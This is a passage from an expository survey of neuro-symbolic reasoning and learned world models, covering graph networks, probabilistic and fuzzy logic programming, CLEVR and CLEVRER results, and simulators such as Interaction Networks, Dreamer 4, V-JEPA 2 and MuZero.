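Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested such chains by having networks decide whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another. Chen trained the networks on paths of up to five edges and tested them on paths of up to twelve. All of them scored 100% on the trained lengths. On longer paths, a graph network with a fixed number of steps scored 51%, where guessing gives 50%, and a fixed Transformer scored 57%. Chen's network, which scored 75%, repeats a single attention block, restricted to the edges of the graph,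 as many times as the user chooses. A message crosses one edge per step, so a fixed number of steps limits how far it can travel, and Chen's network could take more steps for longer paths.

The 75% average includes a sharp drop in accuracy. Given enough steps, the network was perfect up to eight edges and no better than chance at ten, though a wider version solved 84% of the ten-edge cases. On another task, evaluating nested true-or-false expressions, the network had no built-in graph and its accuracy declined gradually. It trained on expressions up to 8 levels deep and was still over 90% correct at 14. Chen concludes that strong built-in structure makes generalisation "precise but brittle".

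Chen also found that when training rewarded a correct answer after every step instead of only after the last one, the network scored 65% to 70% on twelve-edge paths after a single step, before any message could have crossed twelve edges. This shortcut probably relied on clues such as the number of edges in the graph, and the network then failed on ten-edge paths however many steps it took.

When a neural network has no built-in graph, how well it learns one depends on the graph's shape. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) trained Transformers on individual facts about which nodes are connected. Increasing model size helped more on grids than on graphs made of several separate chains.

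### What message passing costs and what it misses

When nobody knows which relations matter, the simplest solution is to include every pair, but the computation grows with the square of the number of objects. Ten objects make 100 pairs, the 135 cells of Two Rooms make 18,225, and a thousand objects make a million. A sparse graph takes less computation, but something has to choose its edges first, and the network can't use a relation that the graph leaves out.

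Message passing can't distinguish some graphs that differ. For example, six identical rooms, each with doors to two others, could form one ring of six or two separate rings of three. A robot can reach every room in the first layout but only half of them in the second. In both layouts, however, every room starts with the same vector and receives the same two messages, so all the vectors stay equal after any number of steps.

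*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves a general limit of this kind using the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. As *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) explains, the test gives each node a colour based on its features, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its current colour and its neighbours' colours. If the test can't tell two graphs apart, no standard message-passing network can either. Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues built a network that distinguishes more graphs (*Provably Powerful Graph Networks*, 2019), but networks of this family need more computation because they work with groups of nodes.

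How much this matters depends on the task. Marking the robot's own room is enough to tell the two buildings apart, because messages from that room reach all six rooms in one and only three in the other. Zopf (2022) found in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* that the test could identify almost all graphs in most standard datasets. Planning seems to be harder. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) attributes the remaining failures of its learned planning policies partly to this limit and partly to the lack of an optimal general policy in some domains.

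Over-smoothing is a more disputed problem. If each node repeatedly averages its vector with its neighbours' vectors, the differences between objects fade. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) lists 30 papers that attribute the poor performance of graph networks with many layers to over-smoothing, and treats the claim as a belief that needs re-examination. In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had confused over-smoothing with vanishing gradients, a general problem in which the training signal fades as it passes through many layers. With standard remedies, such as connections that skip layers, their deep graph networks worked without loss of performance. Chen's results fit this view, since extra steps rarely hurt the network's performance on paths of up to eight edges. That network starts training with a setting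 that keeps about 88% of each old vector at every step.

### New combinations of familiar relations

Better training methods have helped less with problems that combine familiar relations in new ways. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) compared graph networks with Transformer variants on NoRA, a set of short stories about family, school, work and home. The networks had to learn the rules from examples.

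Suppose that John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve. In these stories, anyone with a schoolmate is underage, and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome runs only through John, but the conclusion also depends on Eve, because without her John could be an adult who has moved out.

The training stories needed at most two such off-path facts, and the hardest test stories needed at least three. The table shows how often each network gave exactly the right set of relations. For networks with several variants, the table shows the variant that did best on stories like those in training. NBFNet and EpiGNN are graph networks, and the Edge Transformer keeps a vector for each pair of entities.

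| Network | Stories like those in training | Three or more off-path facts |
|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 34.7% | 3.2% |
| EpiGNN | 52.0% | 0.9% |
| NBFNet | 57.6% | 0.9% |
| Transformer with relation-aware attention | 90.0% | 2.8% |
| Edge Transformer | 90.0% | 3.7% |

The Transformer variants were far better on familiar kinds of story, but every network failed on the new combinations. Das and colleagues explain the graph networks' low scores by their bias towards reasoning along paths. That explanation is less convincing for the R-GCN, since a message from Eve could pass the fact that John is underage to his node in one step. The R-GCN may be able to represent the right rule but not learn it in training.

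In a second version, the researchers made each test story by joining pieces of training stories and renaming the people, so that every part was familiar. The networks still struggled with off-path facts. On a third dataset, about diseases, genes and drugs, EpiGNN did better than the Edge Transformer on the off-path questions, so which design does better depends on the subject.

Das and colleagues also gave the rules explicitly to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It solved almost all the stories without off-path facts, but none of those with three off-path facts and seven steps of inference. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (April 2026) still found that leading language models were clearly weak at handling relational complexity in mathematics, biology and chemistry tasks. Models have improved quickly since then, so these results may not hold for the best current models.

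The stories are easy for a program that applies the rules mechanically. Das and colleagues used such a program, the logic solver Clingo, to produce the correct answers. They gave Clingo the complete rules and the facts in symbolic form, while the networks had to learn the rules from examples.

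## Logic and programs on top of learned perception

A logic solver such as Clingo needs its facts in symbolic form. A system that starts from images has to get these facts from a neural network, so some of them are wrong and most are uncertain. There are three main ways to connect such a network to exact reasoning. A second network can translate a question into a program that runs on a table of detected objects. A probabilistic logic can add up the probabilities of all the situations in which a statement holds. A fuzzy logic replaces "and" and "or" with simple arithmetic on degrees of truth.

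### Programs that run on a table of objects

In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) built NS-VQA to answer CLEVR's questions about rendered scenes. A supervised detector finds the objects and records their shape, size, colour, material and position in a table. Another network translates the question into a program. Ordinary Python functions then run the program on the table, without access to the image.

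Suppose the detector returns these four objects:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Material | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | rubber | 4 |
| 2 | ball | blue | metal | 1 |
| 3 | cylinder | green | rubber | 2 |
| 4 | ball | red | metal | 6 |

A correct program for the question "How many metal things are left of the red cube?" runs seven functions in order, each on the result of the one before. "Scene" returns all four objects, "filter red" keeps objects 1 and 4, and "filter cube" keeps object 1. "Unique" takes that object out of its list, "relate left" returns objects 2 and 3, "filter metal" keeps object 2, and "count" returns the answer, 1. If the answer is wrong, a person can go through the steps and find the mistake.

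The Python functions are fixed, so only the networks need training. The detector learned from 4,000 fully labelled images. The program writer started with 270 questions paired with correct programs, three for each of CLEVR's 90 question templates. Reinforcement learning then trained it on questions with known answers, rewarding programs that gave the right answer. NS-VQA reached 99.8% accuracy, but only 74.4% when the program writer started with one program per template.

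The program also explains the answer, so it matters whether the program is correct. IEP, an earlier system, also wrote programs but ran them with a neural network. Yi and colleagues found that IEP tended to write long, wrong programs that still led to correct answers. After training on 9,000 example programs, it recovered only about half of the correct programs.

Exact execution can't correct errors in the table. In a variant of CLEVR, the training cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and the cylinders red, green, purple or cyan, while the test images swap the two sets of colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below all four rival systems, because its detector had learned to identify shapes by colour. Yi and colleagues then gave the shape classifier greyscale images, and accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4% without training on them. Keeping perception separate from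 reasoning made the cause easy to find and fix.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system, NS-CL, that learns from images, questions and answers, without example programs or labels for colour or shape. Its detector, however, was first trained on 4,000 images with boxes drawn around the objects. Each concept, such as "red", is a learned vector, and an object counts as red to the extent that its colour vector points the same way. Each step of the program passes on a probability for each object instead of a definite list. "Filter red" might return 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.95 for the four objects above. Because these probabilities change smoothly, a wrong answer produces a training signal that can adjust the vector for "red". Mao and colleagues found it essential to begin with short questions about scenes of at most three objects and to add harder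 ones in stages.

The main benefit was that NS-CL needed far less data. The table compares it with MAC, an attention network that also uses no example programs, and TbD, which learned from 700,000 of them.

| System | All training images | 10% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |

NS-CL also stayed at 98.8% after training only on small scenes and short questions, on a test that included larger scenes and longer questions. TbD dropped to 91.9%. However, the part of NS-CL that writes programs had already trained on the full dataset, which made the test easier. The result shows that the learned concepts carry over to new scenes, but not that the system can learn from short questions how to translate longer ones. On questions about ordinary photographs, NS-CL did only about as well as MAC and a simple neural baseline.

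Large language models now do much of the translation. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) describes LEFT, in which a language model turns the question into a formula and learned classifiers supply the values of its predicates. "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" becomes a search for two objects x and y such that x is red, y is blue and a circle, and x is above y. This removes the need for hand-written question templates, but the translation can be wrong. If the model writes above(y, x) instead of above(x, y), the formula is still well-formed, so the executor will run it and answer whether a blue circle is above a red shape.

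### Adding up possible worlds

NS-VQA's table stores one value in each field, so "red" has the same effect whether the detector gave it a probability of 55% or 99%. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepProbLog, a programming language that keeps the probabilities and uses them in its reasoning.

Suppose that an agent is in cell A with probability 0.9 or in cell B with probability 0.1, and never in both. Lava lies to the right of A with probability 0.2 and to the right of B with probability 0.7. The agent has lava to its right if it is in A and there is lava right of A, or if it is in B and there is lava right of B. A possible world is one complete way of settling all these facts, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. There are eight worlds:

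| Lava lies to the right of | Agent in A | Agent in B |
|---|---|---|
| both cells | **0.126** | **0.014** |
| A only | **0.054** | 0.006 |
| B only | 0.504 | **0.056** |
| neither | 0.216 | 0.024 |

In the four worlds in bold, the agent has lava to its right. Their probabilities add up to 0.25, which is the probability of the query. In general, P(q) = Σ_w P(w), where the sum runs over all worlds w in which the query q is true.

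The program encodes the condition "never in both" as an annotated disjunction, a list of alternatives of which at most one is true. This suits neural networks well because a classifier usually outputs such a list, for example ten probabilities for the ten possible digits in an image.

The same sum also trains the network. In one of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, the network gives the first of two digit images a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The probability that the digits add up to 1 is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the label says that the sum is 1, training raises this probability. It acts most strongly on the probability that the second image is a 1, which is multiplied by 0.8 in the sum, whereas the probability that the second image is a 0 is multiplied by only 0.1. The network thus learns to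 read digits from labels that give only their sum, but training strengthens whichever reading the network already considers more probable, which is also how a reasoning shortcut can become fixed.

DeepProbLog multiplies the probabilities of separate facts, which is correct only if the facts are independent. A reflection on the camera lens could easily affect both the position and lava readings. Without independence, the four numbers in the lava example are compatible with any answer from 0.1 to 0.3.

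### What exact inference costs

Eight worlds are easy to list, but 810 true-or-false facts, the same as the number of values in a Two Rooms state, would produce about 10^244 worlds. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all. It keeps only the rules and facts relevant to the query, rewrites them as one logical formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications.

The compilation is necessary because adding up the probabilities of the different ways something can happen may count some worlds twice. Manhaeve and colleagues use the example of a burglary (probability 0.1) and an earthquake (0.2), either of which sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and, if she does, calls. Adding the probabilities for the two causes gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, but the correct probability that Mary calls is 0.14, because the sum counts the worlds with both a burglary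 and an earthquake twice.

For some formulas, the circuit becomes enormous. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* that the underlying problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They measured the reasoning time per training example for adding two handwritten numbers, with a six-hour limit for the whole run. DPNL is their own exact method.

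| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog | DPNL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 s | 0.001 s |
| 2 | 0.478 s | 0.010 s |
| 3 | over the limit | 0.108 s |
| 4 | over the limit | 1.249 s |

DPNL chooses a value for one digit at a time and stops as soon as the remaining digits can't change the result. For example, if the sum must end in 3 and the last digits of the two numbers are 4 and 5, the sum would end in 9, so DPNL doesn't need to try values for the other digits. This saves a lot of computation, but the running time still grows about tenfold with each extra digit.

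The alternative is to approximate. Scallop, another neuro-symbolic language, can keep only the k most probable ways of proving a query. With k = 1, it would consider only the route through cell A in the lava example and return 0.18 instead of 0.25. Leaving out proofs can only lower the estimate in a case like this, which is dangerous when the query is about a hazard. Valentin and colleagues' approximate version of DPNL maintains a lower and an upper bound and can stop at any time. A cautious planner could use the upper bound. With a limit of 0.05 seconds per example, this version read and added four-digit numbers with 83.5% accuracy, about the same as exact DPNL (82.6%). A-Nesi, a faster method that estimates the result with a neural network, reached 65.8% at best.

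When Sinha and colleagues timed the question about the red shape and the blue circle, DeepProbLog took 364 milliseconds per test image and Scallop took 23. At DeepProbLog's speed, a planner that checked 1,000 imagined states one after another would take about six minutes to choose its first move.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over worlds altogether. Every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and each "and" or "or" is a single operation on two such numbers, so the cost grows only with the length of the formula. In product logic, "a and b" is a × b and "a or b" is a + b − a × b. In Gödel logic, "and" is the smaller of the two numbers and "or" the larger. The lava example then gives three different answers:

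| Statement | Probability | Product logic | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, with lava right of A | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| In B, with lava right of B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Lava to the agent's right | 0.25 | 0.237 | 0.2 |

Product logic gives too low a value because its "or" subtracts 0.18 × 0.07 for the case where both statements hold, and the agent can't be in both cells. The result, 0.237, would be correct if the two positions were independent, so that the agent could be in both cells or in neither. For the same reason, product logic gives "the agent is in A or B", which is certain here, a value of only 0.91. Gödel logic gives it 0.9.

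Gödel logic discards most of the evidence. If the chance of lava to the right of B rises from 0.7 to 1, the probability of lava to the agent's right rises to 0.28, but the Gödel value stays at 0.2. A planner that rejects any step with a value above 0.22 would reject the move right under the other two semantics but allow it under Gödel logic.

Another problem with product logic is that the wording of a rule affects its value. "Lava or lava" means the same as "lava", but if "lava" has the value 0.25, product logic gives the longer version 0.44.

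The choice also affects what a network learns, as Belle and Marcus (2026) note in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Suppose a training label says that there was lava to the agent's right. Under probability, the training signal raises "lava right of A" with a weight of 0.9 and "lava right of B" with a weight of 0.1, matching how likely the agent was to be in each place. Under Gödel logic, the weights are 1 and 0, so the network learns nothing about B from this example.

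Fuzzy logic was designed for statements that are true to a degree, such as "the cup is near the edge". Lava is either there or not, so the probability is the number a planner needs, provided that the inputs are calibrated and independent. Fuzzy values can still guide search with little computation, as in the Two Rooms planner. When all the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and consistent with each other, the three semantics agree, so the choice between them matters less when perception is nearly certain.

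### The contest over colliding objects

CLEVR's questions are about what a picture shows, but a planner needs to know what will happen. *CLEVRER* (2019) introduced a test closer to that need. It has 20,000 synthetic videos of colliding objects and more than 300,000 questions, according to *Think before You Simulate* (2025). Descriptive questions are about the objects and events in the video, explanatory questions about what caused an event, predictive questions about collisions after the video ends, and counterfactual questions about what would have happened without one of the objects.

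Suppose a video shows a red ball hitting a blue cube, which then slides into a green cylinder. A list of the events in the video isn't enough to tell whether the cube and cylinder would have collided without the ball. One way to find out is to remove the ball from the first state, use a world model to predict how the remaining objects would move, and check the rollout for a collision.

The neural networks tested on CLEVRER did well on descriptive questions but struggled with the other three types. The researchers' own model, NS-DR, used a symbolic description of the video to connect object recognition, a model of how the objects move, and a program executor. They called it an "oracle model" and a first step. At the time, such purpose-built systems typically did better than general networks on tasks that mix perception with reasoning, so CLEVRER seemed a good argument for using symbols.

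In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), Ding, Hill and colleagues then beat specialised modular systems in three domains, including CLEVRER, with a general network that has no program executor or separate physics model. The network represents the objects in a video as learned vectors, relates them by self-attention, and learns how they move from the videos themselves, without labels. It needed all three of these features to outperform the specialised systems.

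This result is evidence that hand-built programs are unnecessary, but not that all built-in structure is, because the network still received each scene as a set of objects. Objects alone are not enough either. When Mao and colleagues gave MAC a stack of object features instead of the whole image, its accuracy on CLEVR fell from 98.9% to 79.5%.

A later paper, *Think before You Simulate*, reports that its neuro-symbolic system got the best results on all four types of question. In this system, logical rules written for Clingo direct the neural computation, and the logical part takes almost no time to run.

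CLEVRER results don't show which approach would work better in a real kitchen, because the videos are visually clear and much of the difficulty in a cluttered room is separating the objects. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) counts this clarity as an advantage, since failures to separate the objects don't confuse the results. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of work since 2017, criticises the broader habit of testing new methods on synthetic tasks tailored to them, which it considers unsuitable for comparisons. NS-DR was introduced in the same paper as CLEVRER, so it had the advantage of a tailored test, but it still lost to a general network.

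### Built-in structure against scale

Belle and Marcus think neuro-symbolic methods are probably necessary for progress, though not sufficient. They reject the view that "scaling is all you need", which holds that larger networks trained on more data will eventually reason reliably without symbolic methods. They argue that neural networks need too much data, can't easily take in expert knowledge, are hard to explain, may break known constraints, and fail when the world differs from their training data.

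The results on CLEVR support the point about data, but they also show that the advantage of built-in structure shrinks as data increase. NS-CL was more than 30 percentage points ahead of competing models with a tenth of the images and about level with them when all had the full set. Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested NS-VQA on questions that people had written. NS-VQA scored 60.2% and IEP 38.7% with 100 example programs, but with 18,000 they scored 67.0% and 66.6%. Built-in structure seems to reduce the need for data, so it is most valuable where data are scarce, as in robotics.

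The evidence on how well these systems handle changed conditions is mixed. NS-CL performed well on larger scenes, but NS-VQA did worse than competing models when the colours changed, because its symbolic part depended entirely on a detector with the usual weaknesses of neural networks.

Belle and Marcus's best argument is that explicit rules can provide guarantees. A function that counts the items in a list is right for every list, while a network that has learned to count may fail on an unusual one. The argument applies only to systems that execute the rules. Many neuro-symbolic methods only penalise a network during training when it breaks a rule, and Belle and Marcus acknowledge that the trained network may still break it.

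Studies from Apple and Salesforce (both 2025) and a 2022 study of planning found language models unreliable at reasoning. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, describes experiments in which rewording school mathematics problems without changing their logic lowered the models' accuracy. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence about what large networks can do now, and even weaker evidence about what they could ever do.

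Ding and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that there may be "no need to trade off flexibility for performance". In their view, the right "soft biases" and training objectives can give a general network the strengths of a specialised one. The Transformer that learned for itself the distance over which atoms affect each other supports this view, though it trained on millions of examples.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neuro-symbolic. Belle and Marcus include language models that use a code interpreter, though they admit in a footnote that this is debatable. Mättas and colleagues don't count a system just because it calls a tool. They require a symbolic component with defined meanings to take part in learning or inference, for example by executing or checking a formal query that the model writes. On the broader definition, every success of a language model that writes and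 runs code supports Belle and Marcus. A defender of scale can claim the same success, because a general network learned to write the code and nobody built logic into it. Both sides can therefore accept that symbols are useful while disagreeing about whether designers must build them in or a large enough network will produce them when needed.

### Exact checkers in mathematics

In mathematics, a proof that passes an exact checker can be trusted however it was found. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Belle and Marcus count as a neuro-symbolic success, combines a language model with a search through formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean can also check proofs that are too long for anyone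 to read. People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the original problem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. The rules of inference are exact and complete, the system doesn't have to interpret camera images, and a wrong step wastes only computing time. A kitchen robot has none of these advantages, because its rules leave cases out, its facts come from a network that makes mistakes, and some of its errors, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

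## Models that predict what objects will do next

To find out whether the blue cube would have hit the green cylinder without the red ball, a system needs a world model that predicts how the remaining objects would move. In Two Rooms, a short list of handwritten rules was enough. Nobody has such a list for a stack of plates or a spilled glass of water, so researchers usually build the model from recorded transitions, each consisting of a situation, an action and the situation that followed.

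The four main types of predictive model differ in what they have to get right. Graph simulators predict the motion of each object. Latent models predict a summary of the next image. Value-equivalent models predict only rewards and the other numbers a planner needs to compare actions. Program-based models are code that has to reproduce the recorded transitions.

### Graph simulators

Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, introduced the design that *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes as the template for all later simulators of this kind. An Interaction Network receives a list of objects, with properties such as velocity and mass, and a list of the relations between them, such as springs. It predicts each object's velocity one step later, using two small learned networks:

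e_k = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_k)

v'_j = f_O(o_j, x_j, Σ e_k)

Here e_k is the effect of object i on object j, r_k describes their relation (for example, the stiffness of a spring), and x_j is an outside influence such as gravity or a robot's push. The sum runs over all effects on object j. These equations are the edge and node updates of a graph network, without the global vector.

Suppose three balls sit on a line, with neighbouring balls connected by springs of natural length 1. Ball A is fixed at position 0. Ball B is at 1.5 and moves right at 0.3 per step, and ball C is at rest at 2.7. B has a mass of 1 and C a mass of 2. In this example, f_R returns a spring's pull on a ball, which is 0.2 times the spring's stretch and directed towards the other ball. f_O divides the total pull on a ball by its mass and adds the result to its old velocity.

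The spring between A and B is 0.5 too long, so it pulls B to the left with a force of 0.1. The other spring is 0.2 too long, so it pulls B to the right and C to the left, each with a force of 0.04. B's new velocity is 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.24, which takes it to 1.74. C's new velocity is −0.04 / 2 = −0.02, which takes it to 2.68. Feeding the new positions and velocities back in gives the next step, and repeating this produces a rollout.

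A real Interaction Network has to learn such functions from examples. For one test, Battaglia and colleagues simulated six bodies that attract each other by gravity and trained the network on a million single steps. Its mean squared error in predicted velocity was 0.25. An ordinary network that received the same information as one long list had an error of 79, hardly better than assuming that every body keeps its current velocity (82). When the researchers removed f_R, the network still treated each body separately but ignored the others, and its error was 76. Dividing the scene into objects therefore barely reduced the error unless the network could also compute how the objects affect each other.

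The same trained network then made predictions for other numbers of bodies. With three bodies its error was 0.052, compared with 0.21 for a network trained on three. With twelve its error was 7.8, compared with 5.2 for a network trained on twelve and 166 for a prediction that assumed constant velocity. All these networks received exact positions, velocities and masses from a physics engine, so the results don't show how well the method works on objects that another network has found in an image.

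In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to water, sand and a sticky material they called "goop". Their Graph Network Simulator (GNS) represents a material as thousands of particles. The network receives each particle's material and last five velocities, and edges connect nearby particles. After ten rounds of message passing, the network outputs an acceleration a for each particle. A fixed rule then computes the particle's new velocity, v' = v + a, and position, p' = p + v'. The simulator redraws the edges at every step because the particles move.

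GNS trained on scenes with up to about 2,500 particles and later ran with 28,000, and with 85,000 in a space 32 times as large. The researchers judged these larger runs mainly by how they looked, but they measured the error on three-dimensional water like that in training. In a container about 1 unit wide, the typical error along each axis was about 0.0001 after one step but about 0.1, or a tenth of the container's width, over rollouts of 800 steps. Some of this error is harmless. The measure compares each particle with its own true path, so two drops that swap places count as wrong even though the water looks the same. A planner could ignore such swaps when predicting how full a glass will be, but not when predicting where a particular pea in a soup will end up.

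### How noise steadies a rollout

A simulator is normally trained only on correct states. In a rollout it receives its own slightly wrong predictions, which are unlike its training data, so it makes larger mistakes. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues therefore added small random errors to the velocities in the training inputs but kept the correct next velocity as the target.

In the spring example, suppose the noise changes B's velocity from 0.30 to 0.31. The correct next velocity is still 0.24, so the target acceleration changes from −0.06 to −0.07. The network therefore learns to cancel part of an earlier mistake. It can presumably do this only when the mistake is detectable from the input, for example because the recent velocities are inconsistent with each other.

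Moderate noise gave the best rollouts, although more noise made single-step predictions worse. Choosing a simulator by its single-step accuracy would therefore not have selected the one with the best rollouts.

Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe how training on whole rollouts, an obvious alternative, might backfire. If every training example showed a pendulum released from rest, a simulator that couldn't quite predict the swing accurately might store the starting position in the last decimal places of its predictions, and set the velocity to zero whenever the pendulum returned there. It would do well on these rollouts but fail on a pendulum that started with a push.

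Noise has not solved the problem of long rollouts, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) still calls the "binding constraint" on learned simulators. Simulators also depend on material properties such as stiffness. In *Point Cloud Sequence Encoding for Material-conditioned Graph Network Simulators*, Dahlinger, Gyenes and colleagues (2026) point out that most graph simulators require somebody to supply these properties, and present a system that adapts to them from a sequence of 3D scans. For use in planning, the graph also has to include the robot. *AIM* (2026), a simulator for soft objects, adds control points that send messages to the particles around them. The movements of these points are the actions.

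### Latent models that can draw the future

A latent model starts from camera images and needs no list of objects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, trace this line of work to PlaNet, a system that planned from pixels with a recurrent state-space model, and to its successors in the Dreamer series. The state in such a model has two parts, a memory vector h and a randomly drawn vector z:

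h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

z_t ~ q(z | h_t, x_t) with the current image x_t

z_t ~ p(z | h_t) without it

The distribution q uses the current image, while p predicts the same vector from memory alone. Training teaches the model to reconstruct the image and predict the reward more accurately, and pulls p and q towards each other. A rollout has no new images, so the model draws from p at every step. Drawing again can give a different future, which is how the model handles chance. If a door sometimes sticks, it should open in some rollouts and stay shut in others.

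DreamerV3 used a model of this kind in Minecraft, a video game in which players must make a series of tools before they can mine a diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that all its agents found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, without human examples.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, replaced the recurrent network with a Transformer and trained it on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. One network compresses each video frame into latent vectors. A second receives these vectors mixed with noise, together with earlier frames and actions, and learns to recover the clean vectors. To predict a new frame, the second network starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. It also adds a little noise to the earlier frames, for much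 the same reason as in GNS.

The researchers tested the world model by having a person try to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, while the model generated every frame in response to the mouse and keyboard. The player could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and 5 in Oasis, the best earlier model tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis would add large structures that nobody had built. Its pictures were good enough for what World Labs calls a renderer, which only has to look right, but it didn't get the geometry and physics right, as a simulator must.

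Dreamer 4 makes less obvious mistakes. Items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into others, and the model keeps only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so it may not correctly restore a lava pit that has been out of view for longer. Accurate short predictions also weren't enough for an agent to complete long tasks reliably. An agent that practised entirely inside the model found a diamond in only 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour test games, though it obtained an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an agent built on a vision-language model.

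Hafner and colleagues gave the agent extra examples of successful play but kept these out of the world model's training, because they would have made its predictions too optimistic. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of recordings included the player's actions, the model still achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. This matters for robotics, where ordinary video is plentiful but recordings of a robot's own actions are scarce.

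### Latent models that never draw anything

A model that predicts the next image has to predict every detail in it, such as each leaf on a tree. A joint-embedding model avoids this by comparing its prediction with the encoding of the next image instead of the image itself.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the encodings of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This second network receives the encoding of the current frame, the position of the arm and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next frame. Its training also penalises errors after two steps, with its own first prediction as input. To test the encoder, the researchers added a small classifier and had it predict what a person in a kitchen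 video would do next. It scored 39.7% for including the right action among five guesses, a relative improvement of 44% over the previous best.

Joint-embedding models have a weakness called collapse. If the encoder gives every image the same vector, the next vector is perfectly predictable and the model is useless. V-JEPA 2 prevents this by taking its targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. LeWorldModel, which Andreoni and colleagues used for comparison in Two Rooms, has a simpler solution. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train it with only two terms:

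L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual encoding. The second projects a batch of encodings Z onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder if the values along any of them don't form a bell curve. This discourages collapse, because identical vectors would form a single spike. The model has 15 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Dreamer 4's two billion, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours.

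The model's errors are harder to find because it doesn't generate images. Maes and colleagues compared its predictions with altered videos. The prediction error rose significantly in all three environments when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but not when an object changed colour. This is reasonable for a model of motion, but less so if the colour shows that a stove is hot. The researchers also trained a separate network to turn predicted vectors back into pictures. These pictures showed the general layout but not details such as the angle of the robot's gripper.

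Leaving out details is partly deliberate, since the encoder can lower its prediction error by dropping whatever it can't predict. Assran and colleagues consider this an advantage, giving blades of grass as an example of what can be ignored. But some unpredictable things are important, such as whether a child will run into the road.

LeWorldModel also returns a single prediction for each action. Suppose a glass is equally likely to fall left or right, and the two outcomes are encoded as −1 and +1. Predicting either one gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Training therefore favours a prediction halfway between the outcomes, even though that state never occurs.

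### Models that predict only reward, value and policy

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, drops even the requirement to match the next encoding. It turns the current observation into a latent state and then updates that state for each imagined action. From each latent state it predicts the immediate reward r, the value v (how much reward will follow) and the policy p (how promising each action is). During training, it runs through K actions from a recorded game and adds up its errors:

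L = Σ_k [ ℓ(r_k, u_k) + ℓ(v_k, z_k) + ℓ(p_k, π_k) ]

Here k indexes the imagined steps, u_k is the actual reward from the game, z_k is an estimate of value from the rest of the game, and π_k is the policy that MuZero's search produced at that point. Each ℓ measures the difference between a prediction and its target. The sum has no term for predicting what the board or screen will look like.

This was enough for MuZero to match its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero had the rules built in and MuZero's model had to learn how moves change the game. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari video games. A system can evidently play well without a model that reconstructs its surroundings.

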